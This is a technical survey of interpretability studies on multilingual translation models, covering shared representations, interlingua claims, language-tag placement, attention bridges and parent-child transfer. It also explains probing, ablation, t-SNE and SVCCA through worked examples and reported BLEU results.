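# Interpretability Studies of Multilingual Translation Models: Shared Representations, Interlingua and Parent-Child Transfer

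## How multilingual translation models work and what an interlingua would be

A multilingual translation model is a single neural network that translates between many languages. With a separate system for each direction, 200 languages would need 39,800 systems. A single network can also help with languages that have little translated text. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Haddow, Bawden and colleagues, 2021) reports about 280 million parallel sentences (sentences paired with a translation) for English and French in the largest public collection, but 35,000 for English and Fon, a West African language with some two million speakers. If a network can apply some of what it has learned from French to Fon, it can translate Fon better than it could by learning from those 35,000 sentences alone.

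An old idea in machine translation is the interlingua, an internal representation of meaning that does not depend on the source or target language. In a neural network, a representation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for a token, word or sentence at a given layer. Since Google built its multilingual system in 2016, researchers have been looking inside trained models for representations that qualify as an interlingua.

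### One sentence through the network

Meta's NLLB-200, introduced in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), covers about 200 languages and uses the standard encoder-decoder design. To translate "The dogs are sleeping" into Spanish, the encoder reads the English sentence and the decoder writes the Spanish one. The small version has 600 million parameters, with 12 layers in the encoder and 12 in the decoder.

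A tokeniser first cuts the text into subword tokens, pieces from a fixed list. A frequent word such as "The" stays whole, while "sleeping" might split into "sleep" and "ing". NLLB-200 has one list of 256,000 pieces for all its languages. Its developers built the list from 100 million sampled sentences and gave small languages extra weight. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of 1,024 numbers, and adds information about the token's position.

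In each encoder layer, self-attention adds to every token's vector a weighted mix of the vectors in the whole sentence, so the vector for "sleep" carries information about "dogs". A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The top layer outputs one vector per token, and researchers who want to compare whole sentences usually average these vectors.

The decoder writes one token at a time. Before each token it uses cross-attention to take a weighted mix of the encoder's output:

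$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the decoder, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoder. Multiplying queries by keys gives every source token a score, which the formula scales using the key length $d_k$. The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the values are added together using these weights. Just before the decoder writes "perros", a useful mix would give "dogs" a large weight. The decoder also applies self-attention to the tokens it has already written. It then computes a probability for each of the 256,000 possible next tokens, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats until it produces an end marker.

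All information about the source sentence reaches the decoder through cross-attention, which Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, describes as a bottleneck. If a model of this design has an interlingua, the encoder's output is the first place to look. Training gives no direct push towards one. It only raises the probability of the human translation $y$ given the source sentence $x$, token by token:

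$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

### Scoring a translation

Most of the experiments measure quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. It combines the precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$, the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot BP\cdot\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ln p_n\right)$$

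The brevity penalty $BP$ lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If the reference is "the old man reads a book in the garden" and the output is "the old man reads a book in a park", seven of the output's nine words match. The second "a" does not count because the reference has only one. Six of eight two-word sequences match, as do five of seven three-word sequences and four of six four-word sequences. The output is as long as the reference, so there is no penalty, and the score is 72.6.

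The output "in the garden an elderly gentleman is reading a book" keeps the meaning but gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Scoring a whole test set at once reduces the effect of such cases. BLEU still rewards wording over meaning, and many recent studies prefer COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings. A fluent translation into the wrong language also gets a BLEU score close to zero, which matters a good deal for multilingual models.

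### Many languages, one set of parameters

Early multilingual systems shared only some of their parts across languages. Haddow and colleagues describe a 2015 design with a common encoder and a decoder for each target language, and a 2016 design with separate encoders and decoders around a common attention mechanism. The design that prevailed uses one encoder and one decoder for all languages. It needs a language tag to specify the output language. This tag is a special token that stands for a language and is placed in the text like a word.

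Systems differ in where they put it. Google's 2016 model had the target tag at the front of the source sentence, where the encoder receives it. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, used the same layout for a model of 103 languages. NLLB-200 has the source tag in front of the source text and gives the target tag to the decoder. In the notation of *No Language Left Behind*, with $W$ for the source tokens, $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ for the two languages and $v_i$ for the output tokens:

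$$H=\text{encoder}(W,\ell_s),\qquad v_{i+1}=\text{decoder}(H,\ell_t,v_1,\dots,v_i)$$

The encoder's output $H$ is therefore the same whether the translation is to be Spanish or Zulu.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, trained otherwise identical models with four layouts of language tags. All their training pairs included English. The table shows each layout for translating "Hello World!" into Spanish, and the average BLEU on zero-shot directions, which are language pairs that never appeared together in training.

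| Encoder input | Start of decoder text | IWSLT17 | Europarl | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish tag, Hello World! | no tag | 16.00 | 32.25 | 10.69 |
| Hello World! | Spanish tag | 10.44 | 30.73 | 3.11 |
| English tag, Spanish tag, Hello World! | no tag | 1.98 | 8.01 | 4.07 |
| English tag, Hello World! | Spanish tag | 7.67 | 29.81 | 1.91 |

The layouts never differed by more than 0.3 BLEU on the language pairs the models had trained on. Much of the zero-shot gap comes from output in the wrong language. This happened in 77% of the TED translations with the layout in the last row, compared with 13% with the target tag in the source.

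NLLB-200 uses the layout in that last row because its developers found, conversely, that a target tag in the encoder hurt zero-shot translation. *LCS* (2024) also found the NLLB layout best for its own training method. The training data may explain part of the conflict. On Europarl, with almost two million sentence pairs per direction, the NLLB layout trailed the best one by only 2.4 BLEU. The final NLLB-200 was trained on thousands of directions without English. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment here varies tag placement and data together.

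The placement of the target-language tag also affects what a study of the encoder can find. *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (Qu, Ding and Watanabe, 2024) tries to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some had plotted encoder outputs in two dimensions and saw source languages merge. Others used SVCCA, a score of how well linear maps can match two sets of representations, and found the outputs sorted by target language. Qu and colleagues, whose models had the target tag in the source, concluded that the source languages do merge, but inside a region that belongs to the target language. Because the output of such an encoder still depends on the target language, it is not an interlingua as defined above.

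NLLB-200 cannot show this effect, but its encoder does receive the name of the source language. This can be consistent with an interlingua, because an encoder has to distinguish identically spelled words from different languages before it can represent their meanings. For example, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German.

### Joint training and parent-child transfer

There are two ways to let a small language benefit from a large one. Joint training fits one set of parameters $\theta$ to the corpora $D_k$ of many language pairs at once, by minimising the sum of their losses:

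$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_k \mathcal{L}(\theta,D_k)$$

The training corpora can differ greatly in size. In the 53-language dataset that the NLLB team used to test its designs, the smallest corpus had 40,000 sentence pairs and the largest had 186 million. Developers usually train the model on the small corpora more often than their size warrants, which somewhat lowers translation quality for the languages with large corpora. The languages also share a limited number of parameters, and the resulting loss of quality is called negative transfer or interference.

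Parent-child transfer works in sequence. Stap gives it in two steps, here with $D_p$ for the parent's large corpus and $D_c$ for the child's small one:

$$\theta_p=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta,D_p)$$

$$\theta_c=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta,D_c),\quad\text{starting from }\theta=\theta_p$$

The second formula is ordinary training on the small corpus, except that it starts from the parent's parameters. The starting point matters because, with only a few thousand sentences, many parameter settings are almost equally good, and where training begins determines which of them it reaches. If training always found the single best parameters, starting from the parent would not help.

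Training the parent before the child makes it easier to study what a language gains from transfer. The child trains without the parent's data, so whatever it inherits must be in the parameters, and a researcher can reset some of them and see what is lost. Joint training has no separate stages to compare in this way, but it scales better because parent-child transfer needs a new model for every language pair. The two methods can also be combined by using a jointly trained model as the parent.

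### Three claims under one word

"Interlingua" can stand for claims of quite different strength. The weakest is alignment: translations lie closer together than unrelated sentences. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, separate two versions of it. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the representations of a word and its translation, and $s$ a similarity score:

$$\text{weak: } s(u_i,v_i)>\max_{j\neq i}s(u_i,v_j)\qquad\text{strong: } s(u_i,v_i)>\max_{j\neq i}s(u_i,u_j)$$

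*Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) illustrates the difference between weak and strong alignment with French and English. Under weak alignment, "rapide" is closer to "fast" than to any other English word, but the French word "lent" (slow) may be closer still. Strong alignment requires "rapide" to be closer to "fast" than to "lent" as well. To support a claim of either kind of alignment, a study needs parallel text and a comparison with unrelated items. High similarity between translations is weak evidence on its own, because in many models any two vectors look similar.

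A stronger claim is separability: a simple operation can remove the identity of the language and leave the meaning. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, writes the encoder's representation of concept $c$ in language $\ell$ as a sum:

$$e_{c,\ell}=\bar e+\mu_c+\ell+\epsilon_{c,\ell}$$

Here $\bar e$ is the overall average, $\mu_c$ is the contribution of the concept, $\ell$ is a shift common to all words of the language, and $\epsilon_{c,\ell}$ is the remainder. In a two-dimensional example, "dog" is at (3, 1), "cat" at (1, 1), "perro" at (3, 5) and "gato" at (1, 5). Weak alignment holds because "perro" is the nearest Spanish word to "dog", but strong alignment fails because "cat" is closer to "dog" than "perro" is. Subtracting each language's average, (2, 1) for English and (2, 5) for Spanish, moves "dog" and "perro" to (1, 0) and "cat" and "gato" to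 (−1, 0).

The claim would be empty if the operation did not have to be simple, because a complete translation system would then qualify. To test the claim well, researchers estimate the shift on some words or sentences and subtract it from others. They then have to show both that the language has become hard to identify and that the meaning is still there, since setting every vector to zero would also hide the language.

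Interchangeability, the most demanding condition, means that the decoder can use a representation equally well whatever language it came from. This is a claim about behaviour, so geometry alone cannot establish it. A decoder trained on both French and German inputs might handle both well even if their representations lie far apart. Translation directions absent from training are a harder test. Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model on English paired with French and with German, then tested it on German-to-French translation. Direct translation scored 17.00 BLEU, while translating through English, using two directions the model had trained on, scored 26.25.

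A gap of nine points is strong evidence against interchangeability in that model, but it is not a clean measure. In a check on a separate set of sentences, only 60% of the German-to-French outputs were in French, so the score reflects problems with both the representation and the choice of output language. Arivazhagan and colleagues then added a training loss that pulled the encoder's representations of different languages together, which made direct translation as good as translation through English.

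### What each kind of evidence can prove

Similarity scores measure the geometry of a model's representations, so they are the natural evidence for alignment, but they are a poor guide to what the model can do with those representations. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) notes that such scores often correlate only loosely with performance on other tasks, especially text generation.

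A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's representations while the model itself stays fixed. If it can tell French sentences from German ones using only the encoder's output, that output contains information about the language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the ways probes can mislead. A powerful probe may memorise its training examples, so careful studies also train it on random labels and report the difference in accuracy. Probes have some success even on representations from an untrained network. And high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. A language probe is likely to succeed on NLLB-200 because the source tag is part of the input. Failure would be more informative, although Hämmerl and colleagues point out that requiring the probe to fail is a stricter standard than even strong alignment, and that a useful representation may need some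 language-specific content.

To show use, a researcher has to change something. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, put similarity scores and probes on the lowest rung of a ladder of causal evidence, where they establish association only. Interventions stand a rung higher. One kind is ablation, which removes or neutralises part of a model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures how far the main task suffers. If a probe finds language along a direction $w$ of length one, the edited representation is

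$$\tilde h=h-(w^{T}h)\,w$$

In the example with "dog" and "perro", $w$ is the vertical axis, so the edit deletes the second coordinate. If translation quality does not drop, the decoder did not need that coordinate.

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with its value from another. A researcher might encode the same sentence in French and in German, move the French values into the German run, and see whether the Spanish output stays the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removal tests whether the model relies on the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching is the more direct test of interchangeability, but it is awkward to use in translation because two versions of a sentence rarely have the same number of tokens or the same word order.

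Interventions can mislead as well. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews findings that an edit may leave traces of the target property that the model can recover, or may damage other properties correlated with it. BLEU could therefore fall after researchers remove "language" because the edit also removed information about word order or vocabulary. Joshi and colleagues stress that even a clean result holds only for the inputs and edit tested.

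## Google's 2016 system and models built with a shared layer

In November 2016, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues at Google reported that a single network could perform zero-shot translation, and suggested that it had learned a form of interlingua. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes how they made only a small change to Google's existing system, adding the target tag so that they could train it on several language pairs at once. The encoder and decoder are older in design than those of NLLB-200. They consist of LSTM layers, which read a sentence one token at a time, but the decoder receives the source sentence through cross-attention, as in NLLB-200.

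Between 2018 and 2023, several groups tried to build an interlingua into their models, mostly by passing every language through one shared layer.

### Zero-shot translation in Google's system

Johnson and colleagues trained one model on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish text, and a second on those two directions and their reverses. Neither was trained on Portuguese-to-Spanish text, and they scored 21.62 and 24.75 BLEU respectively on that direction. Translating through English scored 30.91, and a model trained directly on Portuguese-to-Spanish text scored 31.50. The loss from skipping English was proportionally larger between Spanish and Japanese, which are unrelated. A model trained on twelve language pairs scored 9.14 translating directly from Spanish to Japanese and 18.00 going through English.

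Adding the reverse directions to training raised the Portuguese-to-Spanish score by three BLEU, although that translation needs neither Spanish input nor Portuguese output. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign of an interlingua. The gain might also be explained by how closely related the two languages are, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with an unrelated pair.

A model trained on English paired with Belarusian, Russian and Ukrainian scored 16.73 on Ukrainian-to-Russian translation, a zero-shot direction. After further training on some direct examples, for 3% of the original training time, it scored 29.92, close to the 30.53 of a model that had direct examples from the start. Across four such directions, the short training closed 85% to 96% of the gap between the zero-shot score and the score with direct examples from the start. The model probably already had most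 of what it needed. The missing part could have been either a better-aligned representation or practice at writing Russian from a Ukrainian source.

### The picture of 74 sentences

To study the model's internal representations, Johnson and colleagues collected 74 sentences, each available in English, Japanese and Korean. A model trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean translated each version into the other two languages, producing 444 translations. At every decoding step, they recorded the context vector, the output of cross-attention. They then reduced the 9,978 vectors to three dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data. The vectors formed clusters, and each cluster generally contained vectors from translations of the same sentence, whatever the source and target languages.

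The paper reports "hints" of an interlingua. Google Research's blog post *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* made a stronger claim, calling the picture "a sign of existence of an interlingua in the network". Some reporting went further. *Why zero-shot translation may be the most important MT development in localization*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual, lists the claim that Google's system had invented its own language among the exaggerations of the time.

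How much the picture supports depends on how t-SNE works. From the distances between the original vectors, it computes a value $p_{ij}$ for each pair, which is high if the two vectors are close neighbours. It computes a similar value $q_{ij}$ from the positions $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the drawing, and then moves the points to make the mismatch $C$ as small as it can:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}},\qquad C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

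The mismatch grows quickly when close neighbours are drawn far apart, but hardly changes when two distant vectors are drawn at the wrong distance from each other. The method also adjusts what counts as close to the density around each point, so a tight group and a loose one can look the same.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) showed in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE will find well-separated clusters if the data has them. However, distinct clusters in a t-SNE plot do not necessarily mean that the data has well-separated clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that the plot does not always show how strongly the original data was clustered, and gives an example in which points that are nearly equally far apart appear as two distinct clusters. It also proves that t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier as an outlier.

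This criticism applies only partly to Google's picture. The method had no information about which sentences were translations of each other, so false clusters would be unlikely to line up with meaning across three languages. The picture is therefore fair evidence that translations are often neighbours, which is roughly weak alignment, but it does not show how far apart the languages lie within a cluster. The test was also easy, because the 74 sentences were on different subjects and could share tokens across languages. The published close-up shows a sentence about the stratosphere with the figures "10km" and "50km", and Johnson and colleagues note that Japanese and Korean text share many tokens, such as numbers and names.

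One result in the same paper fits the interlingua reading badly. The researchers plotted 459 translations of 153 sentences from the model trained only on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish. Many of the zero-shot translations lay in a large separate region, while others fell among the translations from trained directions. Because t-SNE can exaggerate such a gap, the researchers also measured distance in the original 1,024 dimensions. They treated the context vectors of each translation as points along a path, and averaged the distance between the path of a zero-shot translation and that of the same sentence in a trained direction. Larger distances tended to accompany lower BLEU scores, with a correlation of −0.42. That accounts for only about 18% of the variation in BLEU, and difficult sentences might have both unusual representations and poor translations. Still, the representation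 of many sentences clearly depended on the translation direction, which would not happen with an interlingua.

### What multilingual training does to linguistic information

A shared representation might be poorer than one that serves a single language pair. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) tested this with probes in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*. They used Google's tagging method to train LSTM models on English paired with German, Spanish, French and Czech, and trained bilingual models for comparison. The probes predicted a word's morphology (such as case, number or tense), the syntactic relation between two words, and the semantic relation between them. The table gives probe accuracy, in per cent, for Czech-to-English models. The larger versions have about twice as many dimensions.

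| Model | BLEU | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual | 29.6 | 78.9 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Bilingual, larger | 29.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 84.6 |
| Multilingual | 30.0 | 82.1 | 91.8 | 86.8 |
| Multilingual, larger | 31.4 | 84.0 | 88.7 | 87.8 |

The multilingual model did better on all three properties than a bilingual model of the same size, and enlarging the bilingual model did not produce the same gains. The results were worse for decoders. In translation from English into four languages, a multilingual model of the same size lost 1.35 BLEU on average.

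The larger bilingual model controls for model size but not for the amount of training data, since the multilingual models had about 10 million sentence pairs and each bilingual model had 2.5 million. The gains are also weak evidence for an interlingua. Czech case endings have no counterpart in most English words, so an encoder that records them better has not become more language-neutral. The result does show that an encoder can serve several languages without losing linguistic detail.

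### A shared layer of fixed length

At Amazon, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018), in *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, gave every language its own encoder and decoder and put one shared layer between them. The layer is an LSTM that attends to the encoder's output and always produces 50 vectors, however long the sentence is. With $E_j$ for the encoder's vector at token $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ for the attention weights and $h_i$ for the state of the shared LSTM, its output at position $i$ is

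$$I_i=W\,[h_i,c_i]+b,\qquad c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}E_j$$

The decoders receive the source sentence only through these 50 vectors. The model needs no language tags because each language has its own decoder.

The shared layer alone did not make zero-shot translation work. When Lu and colleagues trained only on translation to and from English, zero-shot translation between French and Russian scored below 1 BLEU. This happened because the English decoder received French and Russian input but never English, while the other decoders received only English. Since no decoder had to handle both, the model could learn translation into English and out of English as two separate tasks. Lu and colleagues therefore added a copying task, in which each language's encoder and decoder reproduce the input sentence, so that the English decoder also had to handle English input.

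With copying, the model scored 18.24 BLEU from French to Russian on United Nations texts. A fully shared model like Google's scored 8.77, translation through English scored 20.87, and a model trained on that language pair scored 28.29. From Spanish to French, the scores in the same order were 30.08, 15.04, 31.84 and 41.38. Lu and colleagues took the scores for the other three systems from an earlier paper instead of training the models themselves, so the lead over full sharing is less clear than it looks. In directions with training data, their model scored about one BLEU lower than a bilingual model from English to French and 1.8 higher from English to Finnish.

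They also tested the representation outside translation. They averaged the 50 vectors for each of 5,000 English Yelp reviews and trained a classifier on the averages to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It was right on 91.5% of English reviews and, without further training, on 89.2% of German and 91.1% of French ones. Most of the reviews were positive, so a classifier that always answered "positive" would have scored 82.9%, 86.7% and 88.5%. The representation added 8.6 points in English but only about 2.5 in German and French. The small gains may be partly due to the test, since a simple word-based classifier applied to Google's English translations of the reviews did hardly better.

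### The Helsinki attention bridge

A group in Helsinki made the passage narrower. Vázquez, Raganato and colleagues (2018), in *Multilingual NMT with a language-independent attention bridge*, also used separate encoders and decoders, but their shared layer compresses each sentence into ten vectors. If the columns of $H$ are the encoder's vectors, the bridge computes

$$B=\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1H)),\qquad M=BH^{T}$$

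Each row of $B$ holds one set of weights over the tokens and gives one weighted average in $M$. To stop the ten averages from repeating each other, the training loss includes the penalty $\lVert BB^{T}-I\rVert_F^2$, which is small when different rows give weight to different tokens.

Vázquez and colleagues trained their models on 29,000 image captions in English, German, French and Czech. With training only to and from English, zero-shot scores were between 0.30 and 1.02 BLEU. Adding copying, without any new text, raised the scores to between 19.50 and 26.46. Bilingual models for the same pairs still scored 4 to 14 BLEU higher. The captions are short and have the same content in all four languages, which probably makes this a favourable case.

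Adding the attention bridge to a bilingual model lowered the score by almost three BLEU from English to French, and by less than one for nearly all other pairs. The project's own summary, the University of Helsinki's *Multilingual NMT with an attention bridge model*, reports that the bridge model scored slightly lower than a fully shared transformer, and traces the difference to sentences of 45 tokens or more. The bridge's ten vectors are evidently too few for sentences that long. Vazquez, Raganato and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic study of inner-attention-based sentence representations in multilingual neural machine translation*, found that multilingual training improved results on tests of meaning when they trained a further classifier on the bridge's output, but not on benchmarks without such training.

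### A loss instead of a layer

Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019), in *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training*, shared no parameters at all. They trained separate encoders and decoders for languages $X$ and $Y$ to copy and translate, and added a term $d$ that rewards similar encoder outputs:

$$L=L_{XX}+L_{YY}+L_{XY}+L_{YX}+d,\qquad d=1-\text{corr}(h(X),h(Y))$$

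When $d$ was an ordinary distance, the encoders minimized it by placing all sentences in the same small region. The decoders then had too little information about the source and produced fluent text unrelated to it. Correlation avoids this because it requires the representations of the two languages to vary together, not to coincide.

To add Kazakh, the researchers trained a new encoder against the frozen English decoder and then connected it to the Turkish decoder. This zero-shot combination scored 4.36 BLEU, compared with 4.74 for ordinary models translating through English. Both scores are too low for usable translation, so their closeness means little. In a clearer test with much more data, the researchers added Kazakh through Russian. Zero-shot translation into English scored 5.58, compared with 16.62 for translation through Russian. The added loss also lowered the English-to-Russian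 score on the large Russian–English corpus from 32.33 to 29.48.

A plot of 381 sentences showed English, Turkish and Kazakh in three separate clusters. This alone is not evidence against a common representation, because correlation ignores a constant shift between languages, and such a shift is easy to remove. In a more direct test by Escolano and colleagues, the English decoder scored 90.50 BLEU when it reconstructed sentences from the English encoder, but 14.82 when it translated from the Turkish one. They concluded that a common representation was still far off. The comparison exaggerates the distance, because a translation, unlike a copy, has many correct answers. Copying also requires little understanding. In Belinkov and colleagues' study, an English copying model scored 96.6 BLEU, yet its top layer was about six points worse than those of translation models at predicting semantic tags.

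### A shared layer of variable length

Mao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Variable-length Neural Interlingua Representations for Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, returned to a shared layer but let its length follow the sentence. Their transformer has three ordinary encoder layers and then three interlingua layers, which output as many vectors as the English version of the sentence has tokens. A German sentence and its English translation therefore get the same number of vectors, $n$, and a training loss can compare them position by position:

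$$L_{IA}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(H(X)_i,H(Y)_i\big)$$

When the model is in use, there is no English version to count, so it has to predict how long the English version would be. Mao and colleagues trained all their models on English-centred data. The table gives average BLEU for zero-shot directions and for translation into English.

| Model | OPUS, zero-shot | IWSLT, zero-shot | Europarl, zero-shot | OPUS, into English | IWSLT, into English | Europarl, into English |
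|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable-length layer | 18.9 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| Fixed-length layer | 18.2 | 12.7 | 17.4 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Fully shared | 16.5 | 13.1 | 29.0 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 36.1 |
| Fully shared, through English | 22.0 | 19.9 | 29.5 | – | – | – |

With the variable-length layer, zero-shot translation scored 0.6 to 2.4 BLEU higher than with full sharing, but translation into English scored 2.3 to 6.4 BLEU lower. The length prediction was correct only about 20% of the time. Supplying the correct length on OPUS raised the score into English from 34.0 to 35.2, recovering less than half of the loss.

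Even the zero-shot gain is uncertain. The fully shared model had its target tag in the decoder, the layout that did poorly in Wu and colleagues' tag experiments. Mao and colleagues had to keep the tag out of the encoder for the representation to count as an interlingua. Wu and colleagues' best plain model scored higher on IWSLT than Mao's variable-length model, although the training set-ups differed.

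### Comparisons under equal conditions

In *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You*, Mickus, Vázquez and Attieh (2024) of the Helsinki group later tested whether attention bridges help. They trained six designs on six languages of the United Nations corpus. Every model had the same number of layers and was trained on the same amount of data, with the copying task included. The first two columns of scores come from training on pairs with English, and the last from training on pairs with Arabic.

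| Design | Trained directions, English | Zero-shot, English | Zero-shot, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 34.5 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| One shared transformer layer | 34.0 | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| Attention bridge | 34.6 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Shared decoder | 31.6 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Shared encoder | 35.9 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Everything shared | 33.1 | 17.6 | 23.4 |

The bridges did not improve zero-shot translation over models that shared nothing, while a shared encoder added at least six BLEU points. This reverses the ranking that Lu and colleagues reported. The newer comparison deserves more weight because one team trained all the models under the same conditions, although it covers only six languages and small models.

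In *Dozens of Translation Directions or Millions of Shared Parameters?*, Boggia, Grönroos and colleagues (2023) varied the number of shared layers in a six-layer encoder from none to all, and the number of languages besides English from 3 to 72. Adding languages did not reliably improve translation, and it lowered zero-shot scores unless the models shared more than three layers. Sharing up to about four layers helped zero-shot translation, but sharing all six usually hurt.

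They also trained classifiers on English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and applied them to other languages. The performance gap between English and the other languages narrowed as the models shared more layers, so the representations became more language-neutral. However, accuracy on tests of meaning within a single language tended to fall at high levels of sharing, especially for languages other than English and in models with few languages. Representations can evidently lose some meaning as they become more language-neutral, so a small gap between languages is a good sign only if scores stay high.

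### What a built-in interlingua implies for ordinary models

When a model with a built-in shared layer translates well, it shows that a common representation can carry enough information for translation. A model without such a layer may not form one, because ordinary training lacks the pressures that the designers added, such as copying, alignment losses and a bottleneck. The failures are more informative because they show that shared parameters do not guarantee interchangeable representations. In the first versions of Lu's and Vázquez's models, every sentence went through the same shared parameters, yet zero-shot translation scored about 1 BLEU or less.

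Google's model had neither a bridge nor a copying task, yet it scored above 20 from Portuguese to Spanish. The results of Mickus and colleagues suggest that its shared encoder was responsible for much of this performance. There is thus no reason to expect less sharing in an ordinary model just because it lacks a dedicated interlingua layer, but finding out how much it shares, and in which layers, requires measuring the model itself.

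## One model of 103 languages compared layer by layer

In 2019, Kudugunta and colleagues at Google measured how much an ordinary multilingual model shares between languages, and in which layers. Their model translated between English and 102 other languages. They compared the languages' representations at each layer using a similarity score called SVCCA. Related languages had similar representations. The representations of different source languages became more alike in higher encoder layers but did not fully merge, and the representation of an English sentence depended on the target language.

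### The model and the test sentences

The model is a transformer with 375 million parameters and a vocabulary of 64,000 subword tokens, all shared between languages. It was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, each with English on one side. The smallest language pairs had about ten thousand sentence pairs and the largest about a billion. To give small languages more weight, the researchers sampled a language pair that made up a share $p$ of the data with a probability proportional to $p^{1/5}$, so a pair with 100,000 times as much data as another came up only ten times as often. The model translated low-resource languages much better than separate bilingual models did, and some high-resource languages slightly worse.

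The researchers put together nearly 3,000 test sentences, each available in every language. Differences between two languages' representations therefore cannot come from the content of the test sentences, but they can still come from the training text, whose content varied by language.

### SVCCA step by step

Two languages might encode the same information in different coordinates, and a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would miss the match. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced a score that looks for such matches, originally to compare layers of image networks. The name is short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. Kudugunta's team applied it to two languages at one layer as follows:

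1. Average the token vectors of each sentence, which gives one vector per sentence and language.
2. In each language, find the directions along which these vectors vary most, and keep just enough of them to hold 99% of the variance.
3. Find the linear combination of one language's directions and the linear combination of the other's that correlate most strongly across the sentences. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until one language has no directions left.
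4. Average the correlations $\rho_i$. With $k_A$ and $k_B$ for the numbers of directions kept, the score is

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{\min(k_A,k_B)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

Suppose a model represents four sentences with these averaged vectors:

| Sentence | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 5, 0.5) | (12, −2, 0) |
| 2 | (10, −5, −0.5) | (−2, 12, 0) |
| 3 | (−10, 5, −0.5) | (−6, −4, 0) |
| 4 | (−10, −5, 0.5) | (−4, −6, 0) |

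In language A, the first two coordinates hold 99.8% of the variance, so SVCCA drops the third. Adding the first two coordinates of language B gives 10, 10, −10, −10, which is A's first coordinate, so the first correlation is 1. Subtracting B's second coordinate from its first gives 14, −14, −2, 2, which has a correlation of 0.6 with A's second coordinate. The SVCCA score is the average of the two correlations, 0.8.

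If the third coordinate had been kept, 1.2 times A's second coordinate plus 16 times its third would have reproduced 14, −14, −2, 2 exactly, and the score would have been 1. The search for correlations can put a large weight on a coordinate that barely varies, and with enough coordinates it will match anything. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that a score that no invertible linear map can change cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples.

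### What the score leaves out

Averaging token vectors makes it possible to compare translations that differ in length and word order. It treats each token as equally likely to correspond to every token of the translation. At the embedding layer, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same average. In higher layers, the token vectors carry context, so the averages can differ. But if the model represents one word of a long sentence differently in two languages, the difference will have little effect on the averages.

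SVCCA also ignores a constant shift between languages and any rotation or stretching of the directions it keeps. A score of 1 does not establish even weak alignment, because after a rotation a sentence may be closest to the wrong translation. The decoder processes every language with the same parameters and cannot apply a separate rotation to each, so the score can overstate how much shared structure the decoder can use. However, SVCCA first subtracts each language's average, so a large component common to all vectors, one source of anisotropy, does not inflate the score as it does cosine similarity.

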